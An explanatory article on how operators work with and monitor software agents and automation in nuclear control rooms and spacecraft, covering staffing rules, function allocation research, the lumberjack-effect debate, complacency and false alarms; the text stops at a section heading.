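# Human-agent interaction in nuclear plant control rooms and spacecraft

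## Control rooms, spacecraft and the agents used in them

Human-agent interaction in nuclear plants and spacecraft is the joint work of operators and software agents on the same reactor or space vehicle. An agent is software that monitors the equipment, interprets the situation, and then informs, advises or acts with some independence. Conventional automation, such as a thermostat, follows fixed rules. The operator is the person responsible for the plant or vehicle, and may be a member of the control room staff, an astronaut or a flight controller on the ground.

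Nuclear plants and spacecraft have relied on conventional automation for more than half a century, and most controlled experiments before 2025 tested it. Agents built on language models (programs that learn to interpret and write text by training on large amounts of it) reached plants and space agencies only in the last few years. It is often unclear whether the older findings apply to these agents.

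Researchers in both fields use the term "situation awareness" for an operator's knowledge of what the system is doing, what that means and what will happen next. An operator may read a falling water level correctly and still not know that a leak is the cause, or that the pumps will run dry in ten minutes. Software that takes over reading the gauges can leave the operator without any of this knowledge.

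### The control room

A shift crew runs a nuclear power plant from its control room day and night. Licensed operators handle the controls. The eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, defines a senior operator as someone licensed to manipulate the controls and to direct other licensed operators. The training rule reproduced by FindLaw also lists the shift supervisor, the shift technical advisor, technicians, and non-licensed operators, who typically work valves and pumps out in the plant. The technical advisor provides engineering knowledge when an event puzzles the crew. *Nuclear Power Plant Shift Staffing*, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), also lists fire brigades and emergency response staff.

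Minimum crew sizes in American control rooms date from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, when a reactor core partly melted. In 1980 the NRC sent a letter requiring one senior operator in the control room at all times except in cold shutdown. Each site therefore needed at least two, so that the shift supervisor could still walk about the plant. A rule of July 1983 then fixed minimum numbers for every shift, and the NRC's *10 CFR Part 53, Risk-Informed, Technology-Inclusive Regulatory Framework for Commercial Nuclear Plants* traces that rule to the accident. The commission applies the rule even to absences lasting seconds. The NRC's *Control Room Staffing Below Minimum Regulatory Requirements* describes a case at the Hope Creek plant in 1994, when the supervisor absent-mindedly walked into the next office for about 18 seconds, leaving nobody in the control room with an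 active senior licence. At Shearon Harris in the same year, both reactor operators left for about four minutes while the plant was at power, leaving one senior operator and three non-licensed trainees to watch it.

Crews work from written procedures. In an emergency, one person typically reads each step aloud, and a colleague checks the instrument or moves the control and reports back. An alarm goes off when a measured value crosses a limit, and each alarm has its own response procedure. This works well for a single fault, but a large disturbance can set off hundreds of alarms within minutes, many of them with the same cause, and the crew then has to work out which ones matter.

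No set of procedures covers everything, and US law allows some judgement. Under eCFR's *Facility licensee requirements*, which apply to plants licensed under a new rule for advanced designs, a plant may depart from its licence conditions in an emergency if immediate action is needed to protect public health and no adequate permitted action is apparent. A senior operator, or the equivalent licence holder at a plant of simpler design, must approve the departure first.

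The protection system is separate equipment that brings a reactor to a safe state without operator action when set limits are crossed. Independent channels measure quantities such as neutron flux, coolant pressure and temperature. A common arrangement has four channels for each quantity and trips the reactor when any two pass the limit, so one broken sensor can neither shut the plant down nor prevent a shutdown. On a trip, control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction within seconds. Other automatic equipment starts emergency cooling if the plant is losing water.

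After the chain reaction stops, radioactive decay in the fuel still produces heat, roughly 6 or 7 per cent of full power just after shutdown and around 1 per cent some hours later. For a reactor with a full thermal output of 3,000 megawatts (an illustrative figure), that means about 200 megawatts at first. Someone has to make sure the cooling keeps up for days, and most of the crew's emergency work comes in the hours after the protection system has acted.

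### The spacecraft and the ground

A spacecraft crew is smaller than a nuclear plant's staff and does more kinds of work. Four astronauts flew Artemis II, NASA's ten-day flight around the Moon in spring 2026. Astronauts cannot watch every pump and battery because they also run experiments, repair equipment, treat one another's illnesses and sometimes fly the vehicle by hand, as the Artemis II crew did in piloting tests.

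Flight controllers on the ground do most of that watching. Each sits at a console and follows one major system, such as electrical power or life support, through telemetry, the measurements the vehicle sends down. Specialists in a back room support each controller by following parts of the system in more detail. A flight director weighs the controllers' reports and makes decisions for the whole mission. Usually one person relays these decisions to the crew by radio. A flight surgeon, a doctor on the ground, looks after the astronauts' health.

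The closest equivalent on a spacecraft to a reactor's protection system is fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR), software that finds failed parts and switches them out. On a hypothetical spacecraft with three gyroscopes, the software compares their readings many times a second. If one differs from the other two by more than a set amount for longer than a set time, the software marks it as faulty, stops using its readings and turns on a spare. If the software cannot find a working combination, an uncrewed spacecraft usually enters a safe mode, in which it points its solar panels at the Sun, switches off nonessential equipment and waits for instructions.

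Engineers can design a reactor's protection system around one state, shut down and cooled, that is nearly always safer than the others. A spacecraft halfway through a landing has no such state and cannot wait. Its fault detection, isolation and recovery (FDIR) system must keep the engines and computers working with whatever parts remain, and a needless switch-over can do as much damage as a fault.

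### What an agent may do

For an operator, the most useful fact about an agent is what it is allowed to do. It may find information, advise, act after a person consents, or act alone.

The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) answers staff questions by searching industry records. The Californian company Atomic Canyon (2026) developed it with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the research institute EPRI and the Nuclear Energy Institute. A member of staff types a question in ordinary language. Retrieval models turn passages of text into strings of numbers, which are similar for passages with similar meanings, and the search picks the records closest to the question. A language model then writes an answer that cites those records. According to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), the retrieval models were trained on more than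 53 million pages of NRC data. NIVA has one assistant for regulations, guidance and technical reports and another for operating experience, the industry's accounts of past events. A reader can catch a wrong answer by opening the cited record, but a relevant event that the search missed is harder to notice because nothing on the screen points to it.

An advising agent goes further and proposes what to think or do. One example is NASA's Crew Medical Officer Digital Assistant, which has so far been tested only on the ground. *NASA tests offline medical AI assistant for astronauts* (Tarre, 2026) describes how it helps the crew member in charge of medical care to diagnose and treat symptoms when no doctor on Earth can answer. It uses one model to reason over text and another to examine images of the patient's symptoms. An earlier prototype relied on remote computers, but the version being tested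 runs offline on a twin of the computer aboard the International Space Station. The developers package each model with the software it needs in a container, a sealed bundle that runs identically on different machines, so that engineers can check exactly what is running. NASA's leadership has not yet seen a demonstration or decided whether to take the assistant further. The astronaut decides on the treatment, but a crew with no doctor aboard may have little to check the advice against.

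The clearest recent example of an agent's plan being carried out only after people consent comes from Mars, where there is no crew. TechTarget's *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* reports that NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used Anthropic's model Claude to plan drives that the Perseverance rover carried out on 8 and 10 December 2025. The model examined orbital images and elevation data, identified boulder fields, sand ripples and bedrock, and plotted a path of waypoints between them. The laboratory's engineers send the rover its drive plans, so it does not follow the model's plan until they decide to send it. How much protection this gives depends on how well they check the plan.

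Both fields have long used software that acts on its own, and nearly all of it is conventional automation. Examples include the protection system, FDIR and the everyday control of a pressurised water reactor, the most common type of power reactor. OPEN100's *Control*, part of a published reactor design, describes a controller that averages the temperatures of the water leaving and returning to the core, and adjusts core power to hold that average at a set value. If the turbine draws more steam, the water comes back cooler and the average drops, say from 308 to 305 degrees Celsius (illustrative numbers). The controller then raises core power, without anyone approving each adjustment, until the average returns to the set value.

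Some nuclear plants change their output to follow demand on the grid, and an operator or a system must be able to refuse a demand that would endanger the plant. The US regulations in the eCFR allow this to be an operator, an automated control system, or a protection system with tighter limits than usual. Any one of the three is enough, so at a plant that qualifies, an automated system may refuse a demand without an operator's involvement.

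### What agents do in late 2026

Atomic Canyon announced on 18 August 2026, after a six-month pilot, that NIVA was available to the whole North American fleet, though not necessarily in use across it. Constellation Energy, which runs 21 reactors according to World Nuclear News and 26 according to Atomic Canyon, was among the first users. According to an October report in IEEE Spectrum, quoted at length in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026), nearly all of the 94 US reactors have been offered AI tools this year, including tools other than NIVA, and most have accepted. Nuclearn, a competitor whose software also searches records and helps with paperwork, says it has over 65 US partners.

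According to the same report, humans oversee the language models from both companies, and the models "don't go anywhere near power plant operations". Atomic Canyon plans to pilot NIVA's next module, a troubleshooting assistant, before the end of the year. It would guide staff through technical questions, which may bring NIVA closer to operational decisions without giving it any control. Its advice will need stricter testing than document search, because a plausible but wrong diagnosis can send a crew to the wrong procedure.

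NASA has used an agent closer to a safety decision. Before Artemis II, an internal tool called Holy Grail searched ten domains of data for evidence on whether the mission was ready to fly, linked findings across them and wrote summaries on request. In FedScoop's *From space photography to mission readiness, NASA turns to AI*, Troy LeBlanc, chief information officer of the Johnson Space Center, said his team built it in November 2025 for the Moon to Mars Program's safety office, using Google's models. He said it helps prepare "risk-based recommendations" but does not answer the go or no-go question. Even a summary with no recommendation can affect that decision through what it leaves out. LeBlanc was describing his own team's tool, and FedScoop found no entry under its name in NASA's public inventory of AI uses.

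In another project, NASA is working with Microsoft on a prototype agent that would fill one position in a flight controller's back room during flights and talk with the controller over the headset. NASA first wants to test whether the agent helps controllers respond faster to unusual telemetry. Most of NASA's 400 or more listed uses of AI are also still at the pilot stage or earlier.

No public report up to October 2026 describes a language-model agent in command of a power reactor or a crewed spacecraft. The closest examples are experiments and plans. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports that engineers at Purdue University adjusted the power of a small research reactor remotely and automatically. *INL Enlists NVIDIA on 'PROMETHEUS' AI Effort to Halve Nuclear Deployment Timelines* (POWER Magazine) reports that Idaho National Laboratory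 is working with the chip maker NVIDIA to prepare PROMETHEUS, a demonstration of an autonomous reactor under AI control. In July the Chinese Academy of Sciences presented ADANES, which *Can an AI Black Box Be Trusted to Run a Nuclear Reactor?* (Zaremba, 2026) calls a five-layer AI system for controlling reactors. That article is a news account of a plan and gives no evidence that the system is running.

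US law is a further obstacle. Under the rule for existing plants, as reproduced by the online law library Chan Robles, only licensed operators and senior operators may manipulate the controls, with narrow exceptions. The rule for new designs has a matching clause, and both apply to people. Automatic controllers count as part of the plant, and the NRC reviews them with the rest of the design. An agent that moved control rods would presumably have to qualify as equipment too, and it is hard to see how a language model, whose answers can vary from one run to the next, would meet standards written for fixed logic.

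Those standards are changing. Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (2026), which tracks the rewriting of NRC rules under a 2025 presidential order, lists the rule for new designs as final since 30 March 2026. Its expected dates are 30 October 2026 for adopting a newer edition of IEEE 603, the engineering standard for reactor safety systems, and early 2027 for several rules on licensing and oversight.

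### What sets these workplaces apart

Plenty of people now work with agents in offices, where a mistake costs an afternoon. Six conditions make reactors and spacecraft different.

Operators have little time to act and cannot choose when they will need to. The protection system handles the first seconds of a reactor accident, but the crew may have only minutes to find a leak. A pilot can have even less time during a launch or landing. An agent that hands over control must therefore do so early enough for the operator to understand the situation before having to act.

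Some commands can cause irreversible harm, such as a melted reactor core, a spent rocket stage or the loss of a cabin's air. When an operator and an agent share control, the operator needs to see such a command before it takes effect and be able to stop it.

Most operators will never face a serious accident outside a simulator, and an agent's good record over thousands of routine shifts is weak evidence of how it will behave in an emergency. Operators need regular practice in monitoring the agent while it fails and in taking over from it, because ordinary work will not provide any.

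Sensors measure only part of a system's state. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open while a control room light suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Software relying on that circuit would have started from the same error. A monitoring display therefore has to separate what instruments have measured from what the agent has inferred.

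Control rooms and spacecraft have small crews, and an emergency multiplies their work while putting them under stress. A crew of four astronauts cannot spare one person to supervise software, and neither can a control room staffed at the legal minimum. Checking the agent must take less of the operator's attention than the agent saves, especially when the workload is highest.

Control room operators can telephone engineers and call in more staff, but a spacecraft crew may be far from help. According to TechTarget's report, a message from a crew near Mars takes up to 24 minutes to reach Earth, and the reply can take just as long. At times the crew may have no link at all. They must be able to take control from the agent with only the knowledge, tools and authority they have on board.

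## Dividing the work between operator and agent

Designers of a control room or a spacecraft have to decide which tasks to give to machines and which to people, a decision engineers call function allocation. A poor division can go unnoticed for years, because it may show only when the machine stops working and an operator has to do a task he or she has rarely done.

### From a list to four stages

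The best-known early guide is a two-column list in a 1951 report on air traffic control, which the psychologist Paul Fitts prepared for the US National Research Council. It rated people as better at noticing faint signals, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines as better at calculation and at fast, forceful or repetitive work. Because the list compares people and machines one ability at a time, it gives little help with a job that needs several abilities at once. Machines have also since gained some of the abilities it listed as human strengths.

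Later methods relied on measurements of how well people perform particular tasks, but few such measurements existed. In 1985 the researcher H. E. Price wrote, "Such data do not now exist, and they probably never will." Greg Jamieson of the University of Toronto and Gyrd Skraaning of Norway's Institute for Energy Technology quote him in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* and think he was right.

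Other researchers graded machines by how independently they act. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew up a ten-level scale in 1978 for undersea robots. At level five the machine acts once a person approves, and at level six it acts unless the person objects within a set time. In *Preliminary Framework for Human-Automation Collaboration* (2015), Oxstrand, Le Blanc and Spielman chose a shorter scale made for nuclear plants. Its five levels, from least to most automated, are fully manual, shared control (here meaning only that some functions are automatic and others manual), operation by consent, operation by exception, and fully automatic.

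A machine may do one part of a job alone and leave another part entirely to people, so a single level of automation does not fully describe the job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits the work into four stages, each with its own level: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. NIVA, the search assistant for nuclear staff, works mainly at the first two stages. The language model that planned drives for the Perseverance rover reached the third. A reactor's protection system covers all four stages for the few actions it takes.

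Parasuraman and colleagues proposed judging each choice about automation first by its effect on people's mental workload, situation awareness, skill, and complacency, which means checking a machine less often than its reliability warrants. Designers would then consider the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action. Later researchers combined stages and levels into a "degree of automation", which is higher if a machine works more independently at a given stage or also takes over a later one.

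### A ruptured tube, stage by stage

In a pressurised water reactor, hot water from the core flows through thousands of narrow tubes in each steam generator and boils the water around them, making steam that drives the turbine. If a tube breaks, radioactive water escapes into the steam side, and some of it may reach the open air through relief valves. The crew has to find the damaged generator, shut it off and keep cooling the reactor through the others. NRC staff work through this accident in a research review, *What Can the History of Function Allocation Tell Us About the Role* (2025). The account below follows their division of the work and adds a hypothetical agent at stages where one might help.

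The first signs are falling pressure and water level in the reactor's cooling circuit, rising water in one steam generator, and possibly an alarm from the radiation monitor on that generator's steam line. An agent could bring these scattered readings together on one display. Meanwhile, the protection system reads its own sensors and will probably trip the reactor before anyone has worked out what has happened. The operator is the backup in this step and trips the reactor by hand if the automatic trip fails.

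The next step is analysis. A broken pipe elsewhere in the cooling circuit also lowers the pressure, but it does not put radioactivity into a steam line. An agent could compare the generators, name the one that is probably leaking and show the readings behind its answer. If the crew shuts off a healthy generator by mistake, it loses part of its cooling while the leak continues.

The operator then chooses what to do. Written procedures specify much of this choice in advance, and conventional automation could follow the same rules. Judgement matters when the evidence conflicts or a second fault appears, such as a valve on the damaged generator that will not close. The NRC staff leave this higher-level decision-making to the operator.

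Carrying out the decision takes many quick steps. In current practice, the operator stops the main feedwater to the damaged generator, closes its main steam isolation valve, shuts the steam line drains and the blowdown valves (which normally draw off impurities), and directs auxiliary feedwater to the other generators. According to the NRC staff review, automation could take over these steps during the event and free the operator to think, though the law on who may operate the controls limits this.

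Natural circulation can partly cool the core without a pump or a command. Water heated by the core rises, releases its heat in the intact steam generators and sinks back. Either the operator or the agent must still monitor the temperatures to confirm that this is working. Passive cooling also depends on earlier human work, because a valve left closed after maintenance can weaken it. An allocation that lists cooling only as a natural process therefore leaves out the people who maintain the valves.

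### What the NRC staff found

The NRC's guidance on function allocation rests largely on work it published in 1983. Its staff searched later literature for grounds to change it, especially for new reactors that will rely more on automation and passive cooling. They ran 64 search terms in three databases and found 8,729 unique records. Screening the titles and abstracts, then doing a first reading of the full texts, reduced these to 164. They also found 44 more relevant items by checking reference lists. The final set held 123 sources.

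The NRC staff review found 111 sources that discussed how to keep people in the loop. An operator is out of the loop after losing situation awareness or skill because a machine has been doing the task. The review reports that all 111 favoured changing the division of work during operation over fixing it in advance. The machine takes over routine tasks when the operator has too much to do and hands some back when the operator has too little, which also maintains manual skills. Most of the sources favoured letting the operator decide when the division changes. Others had the system trigger the change based on the number of incoming tasks, the operator's performance or bodily signals such as heart rate.

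Nearly all of the same sources recommend leaving decisions to people, and having only people decide where the risk is high. The literature also strongly favors moderate automation, roughly levels five and six on the 1978 scale.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The staff counted recommendations and did not pool measured effects, so agreement among 111 papers cannot show how much safer a changing division of work is, or whether it is safer at all in a control room. Most of the qualitative frameworks derive from the 1978 scale or the 2000 model, and papers that share a source tend to agree. To keep the work manageable, the staff dropped any search term that returned more than 1,000 results, apparently including terms as central as "function allocation", and relied on reference lists to find the papers they had missed. They also excluded research on driving, which includes much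 of the work on joint control.

The sources give two reasons for keeping decisions with people. The first is that machines lack judgement and expertise, which is a claim about the machines of the time and could stop being true as agents improve. The second is that a person who makes the decisions stays ready to take over, which would hold however capable the agent became. The review reports no experiments that test either reason with agents built on language models. It mentions such models mainly as a tool for future work on allocation methods.

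### The claimed trade-off

The second reason rests on the lumberjack effect, the claim that more automation improves routine work and lightens the operator's load but makes performance worse when the automation fails. The name comes from the idea that taller trees fall harder. The usual explanation is that operators with less to do look at the process less often, so they have lost track of its state when they have to take over.

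Linda Onnasch and colleagues tested the claim in 2014 with a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of earlier studies, covering 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. The experiments measured different things on different tasks, and few reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each experiment from least to most automated and the results from worst to best. They treated two results as tied unless the difference was statistically significant. They then calculated Kendall's tau, which measures how far two rankings agree. A tau of +1 means full agreement, 0 means none, and −1 means a complete reversal. If performance improved significantly with each step up across three degrees of automation, tau is +1. If it was significantly better only at the highest degree, tau is about +0.82.

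Averaged over the experiments, routine performance improved as automation rose (tau = +0.51), but situation awareness declined (−0.29), as did performance after people had to resume the task by hand (−0.34). Workload also fell (−0.24), though this just missed the usual threshold for significance. One of the strongest results came from a spaceflight experiment in which Li, Wickens and colleagues had people control a simulated robotic arm. In the meta-analysis, its tau was +1 for routine performance and −1 for situation awareness.

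The pattern was stronger in the six experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose the action. In these, tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. The second figure should be treated with caution because it appears to rest on only two experiments; the others did not measure performance after a complete breakdown. In the tube rupture, an agent that only analysed information would name the leaking generator, while one that also chose the action would tell the crew to isolate it. A language model meant only to diagnose can end its diagnosis with a recommended step, and so choose the action without anyone intending it to.

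Onnasch and colleagues doubted that any middle degree of automation is safe, because each increase seemed to add some risk. This is in some tension with the NRC staff review's preference for moderate levels, but both lead to the advice that operators should keep some role in choosing actions.

Ranking the results also discards their size. A small but statistically significant difference counts as much as a huge one, and an experiment too small to detect a real difference counts as a tie. The meta-analysis can therefore show a consistent direction across many laboratory tasks, but designers cannot use it to estimate how much performance will drop when a given agent fails. Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments, often after brief training.

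### Licensed crews in a simulator

Jamieson and Skraaning doubted that the effect would carry over to professionals. In their article on levels of automation, they singled out the four experiments whose participants were not students. With more automation, routine performance improved among airline pilots and got worse among military personnel doing an unfamiliar task. The other two experiments, one with air traffic controllers, showed no effect. These results offer little support for the trade-off, but they are a weak test of it because only the study of controllers seems to have measured performance after a failure.

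In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning report a test of their own that used data from a 2002 experiment at the Halden Reactor Project in Norway. The experiment took place in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole nuclear control room. Eight licensed crews ran realistic test procedures on the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automated help from a computerised procedure system. In some runs a valve failed to close.

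Jamieson and Skraaning (2018) report in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of the prediction, though the result was right at the conventional threshold for significance (F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05). The degree of automation had no significant effect on workload or on how crews handled the failure. Operators did report more out-of-the-loop difficulty with more automation, which supports the lumberjack effect (F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01).

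Christopher Wickens, who co-authored both the 2000 model and the meta-analysis, replied with Onnasch and two others in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020; DOA is degree of automation). They raised five objections, the most serious being that the automation never failed. A valve in the plant failed, but the procedure system kept working. Better help with a plant fault might well improve the response to it, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the automation itself stops or gives wrong advice.

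A second objection is that the measure of situation awareness tested whether operators knew how important various readings were at a given moment, not whether they knew the current values. An operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues add that the answers partly reflect general knowledge of the plant. This is a weaker objection because the same crews worked under all four conditions and presumably knew the plant equally well in each. But the procedure display may have indicated which readings mattered, which would raise scores without improving operators' grasp of the plant's state.

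They also objected that the study did not measure routine performance, gave too little weight to the operators' own reports of difficulty, and may have had too few crews (eight) to reveal a difference. A small sample could well explain why the study found no effect on the response to the failed valve, but it does not explain well why situation awareness moved significantly in the wrong direction.

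| As automation increases | Meta-analysis of 18 experiments (average tau) | Licensed crews at Halden |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | Better (+0.51) | Not measured |
| Performance after a failure | Worse (−0.34) | No significant effect; a valve failed and the support system did not |
| Workload | Lower (−0.24, just short of significance) | No significant effect |
| Situation awareness | Worse (−0.29) | Better, on a measure of which readings matter |

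An earlier experiment on procedure automation, in a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, measured routine work. According to Jamieson and Skraaning, automated procedures made this work more efficient (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014), while performance during failures, situation awareness and workload did not change. But most participants were engineers, although a later table in the same slides lists them as licensed operators. They worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system, so the null results are weak evidence about how automation affects people who depend on it.

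In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered the five objections and kept their sceptical conclusion. They returned to the central objection in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), which uses three aviation safety events to argue that researchers often define automation failure too narrowly. In real accidents, it can be hard to separate a fault in the automation from a fault in the equipment it controls. Endsley (2024), a leading researcher on situation awareness, maintains that their case against the lumberjack effect is unsupported.

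The Halden result shows that more automation need not reduce every kind of awareness in trained crews while the automation works, but not what those crews would do if the procedure system skipped a step or froze. An experiment to settle this would use licensed crews, measure routine work, make the support system itself fail, and ask operators for current readings just before the failure. Until someone runs it, designers have good reason to plan for the trade-off, because losing some training time to unneeded practice is less serious than the possible loss of the plant if a crew has practiced too little.

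### Work that does not fit a scale

Jamieson and Skraaning also object that it may be impossible to determine the degree of automation in a working plant, which would be a problem even if the lumberjack effect were real. They reanalysed a 1998 simulator study in which experts had classed six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. They tried to check the classes by measuring how often, and for how long, controllers, protections and automatic sequences were active, and comparing this with the operators' manual work. Different formulas gave different results, and almost any classification was possible.

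Some airlines had the same trouble after writing fixed levels of automation into their policies, according to a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration cited by Jamieson and Skraaning. Pilots can switch on the autopilot, automatic throttle and other functions in different combinations, so no single scale of levels described what they did. The airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation.

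This criticism applies less to the four stages than to a single scale, because a designer can ask, for each task, who gathers information, who analyses it, who chooses an action and who carries it out. But the stages still leave out the rest of the crew. While planning for highly automated nuclear plants, Jamieson and colleagues had to ask whether operators should deal with many separate agents or with one that represents them all, and whether one crew member should talk to it or the whole crew should hear the exchange. They found no useful guidance on either question in research on levels of automation.

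## How operators monitor an agent

An operator who gives part of a job to an agent has to check the agent's work. In each monitoring cycle, the operator samples the displays, compares the readings with their expected values, notices any difference, and decides whether the fault lies in the plant or in the agent.

Each step can fail, even with a very simple machine. For example, suppose a controller holds the water level in a steam generator at 50 per cent by adjusting a feedwater valve, which is normally 40 per cent open (all numbers are illustrative). If a pipe between the valve and the generator develops a slowly growing leak, the controller keeps the level steady by opening the valve one percentage point every two minutes. An operator who samples only the level sees 50 per cent for two hours, until the valve is fully open and the level starts to fall.

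An operator who also checks the valve position has to know that it should be near 40 per cent, and the valve moves too slowly for the movement to be obvious. After noticing an abnormal position, the operator still has to explain it. Water may be escaping, or a faulty level sensor may be making the controller overfeed the generator. A second level gauge would help the operator tell which. If it also reads 50 per cent, the water is going somewhere else, and if it reads 70 per cent, the first sensor is probably wrong.

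### The job that automation leaves behind

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that people are badly suited to monitoring automated systems. Designers automate a task because a computer does it better than a person, and then ask a person to check the computer.

She first cites vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to do the monitoring, and someone then has to notice if the alarm stops working. Some plants make operators write readings in a log to keep them alert, but people can copy down numbers without taking them in.

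Monitoring is also difficult because a computer can weigh more variables than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. The operator can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the designers chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has little reason to overrule it. Bainbridge called this kind of monitoring "an impossible task". She also pointed out that automatic control can hide a failure by correcting for it, as the feedwater controller does, until the trouble is beyond control.

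She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously and to raise an alarm when they make unusual corrections. If operators must follow a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them at a pace and by methods that people can follow, even if that is less efficient. She advised against adding artificial failures to keep operators alert, because the operators would then stop trusting the machine.

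She bases her argument on other people's experiments, and how strong it is depends on the decision being checked. An operator cannot recompute a thousand valve adjustments, but needs only seconds to confirm an agent's claim that one steam line is radioactive. A language model's diagnosis falls between the two. The operator can look up each reading it cites, but may have to repeat the diagnosis to find out whether the model missed something.

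### Complacency and automation bias

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiments to measure how complacency affects the detection of failures. Forty people worked at a simple flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. They kept a target centred with a joystick and balanced the fuel tanks by hand, while conventional automation monitored a set of gauges.

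*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes what appears to be the first of the two experiments, which had 24 participants. In each ten-minute period, 16 faults occurred, each pushing the pointer on one of four gauges away from the middle. When the automation caught a fault, a red light came on and the pointer returned to the middle within four seconds. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on, and the participant had ten seconds to notice the pointer and press a key.

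For one group, the automation's reliability stayed constant. It caught 14 of every 16 faults for half of the group and 9 of every 16 for the other half. For a second group, it switched between these two rates every ten minutes. The second group soon caught more than 80 per cent of the faults that the automation missed, while the first group caught only about a third. Within the first group, this share did not differ significantly between people whose automation missed nearly half the faults and those whose automation missed an eighth.

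In the other experiment, participants had only the gauges to monitor, and they detected failures very efficiently regardless of how the automation behaved. People stopped looking when they had something else to do and the machine seemed predictable, so boredom alone does not explain the misses.

Even someone who checks at sensible intervals will miss some faults that last ten seconds, so a missed fault does not prove that they checked too rarely. The experimenters had also told participants to concentrate on the two manual tasks. But the automation missed as many faults on average in both groups, and the group that caught more of them did not do significantly worse at tracking, so the first group could evidently have watched better.

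Real agents fail far less often than this automation did. Oxstrand and colleagues conclude from the literature that the more reliable a machine is, the less likely an operator is to recognise a failure, especially under a heavy workload. The 1992 experiment did not show this effect, but it compared only two levels of reliability, both far too low for a control room.

Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice, or assuming nothing is wrong when it gives no warning, instead of checking other evidence. *Experiments performed in Halden simulators* (Bye, 2020) describes a test with a computerised procedure system that checks plant readings for the crew. The system shows a green tick if a reading meets a step's requirement and a red cross if it does not. Experimenters made some of these marks wrong. Participants without operating licences at a training centre found the false crosses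 but missed the false ticks, because a cross interrupts the work and prompts a second look, while people can continue past a tick without checking it.

In a follow-up at a nuclear plant's own training simulator, the crew checked everything, as the plant's working rules required and its training had taught them to do. The result is encouraging and suggests that automation bias depends on working habits as well as on the machine, but the evidence is limited because the slides include no counts. Confirming what a computerised procedure has already checked also adds to the shift supervisor's workload.

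### Losing track of the situation

An operator may check the right display often enough and still have no expectation of what it should show. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a simulated car-navigation task. An expert system, a program that applies stored rules, gave different participants different amounts of help, from none through advice to full automation. The system then failed, and the participants had to make the decisions themselves.

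People who had left the decisions to the expert system had lower situation awareness and took longer to decide after the failure. They still knew the basic facts but understood less well what those facts meant. Endsley and Kiris blamed the change from active to passive thinking, because someone who has to choose a route works out why one road is better than another, while someone watching a program choose doesn't have to. Keeping people involved in the choice reduced the loss. The experiment measured decision time and awareness after an obvious failure, so it doesn't show how often people detect hidden ones.

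A later experiment with thirty people complicates the explanation. In *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber found that people recovered worse from a failure if the machine had been carrying out the actions. But people were more aware of the situation when the machine chose the action, perhaps because they had more time to look around.

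Handing a task to automation for a short time may do little harm. In another experiment from the 1992 report, participants resumed a task after ten minutes of automation with no significant loss in performance, though each group had only six people. While the automation ran, they noticed between a quarter and a half of its small irregularities, depending on the task.

### Why most alarms are false

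Alarms relieve the operator of the noticing, but the rarity of real faults creates a new difficulty. Suppose an agent checks once an hour for a fault that is present in one check out of 10,000. It raises an alarm in 99 per cent of the checks when the fault is present, and in 1 per cent of those when it is absent. These figures are illustrative, and few detectors do as well. Bayes' rule gives the chance that an alarm is real by dividing the true alarms by all alarms:

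P(fault | alarm) = (0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.01) ≈ 0.0098

About 99 alarms in 100 are false. In 10,000 checks, which take nearly 14 months, the crew can expect one real fault and 100 false alarms, or a false alarm every four days. Making the detector perfectly sensitive barely changes the share of false alarms. Cutting its false-alarm rate to 1 in 10,000 raises the chance that an alarm is real to about half. Requiring a second detector with the original error rates to confirm each alarm has the same effect, but only if the two make their errors independently, which they won't if both read the same broken sensor.

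Crews who often get such false alarms learn to respond slowly, or to silence the alarm first and investigate later. This is partly reasonable, because any single alarm is almost certainly false. But the right response also depends on how much harm a missed fault could cause. If each check takes ten minutes, the false alarms take about 17 hours of work for every real fault, which is worthwhile if it prevents damage to a reactor core. In an emergency, when dozens of alarms arrive together, the crew may not have ten minutes to check each one.

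Designers can raise the alarm threshold to reduce false alarms, but the agent will then miss more real faults. A crew that has come to trust that no alarm means no fault will not be looking for them. Showing the readings behind each alarm lets the crew dismiss false ones faster without making the agent less sensitive.

### Plant or agent

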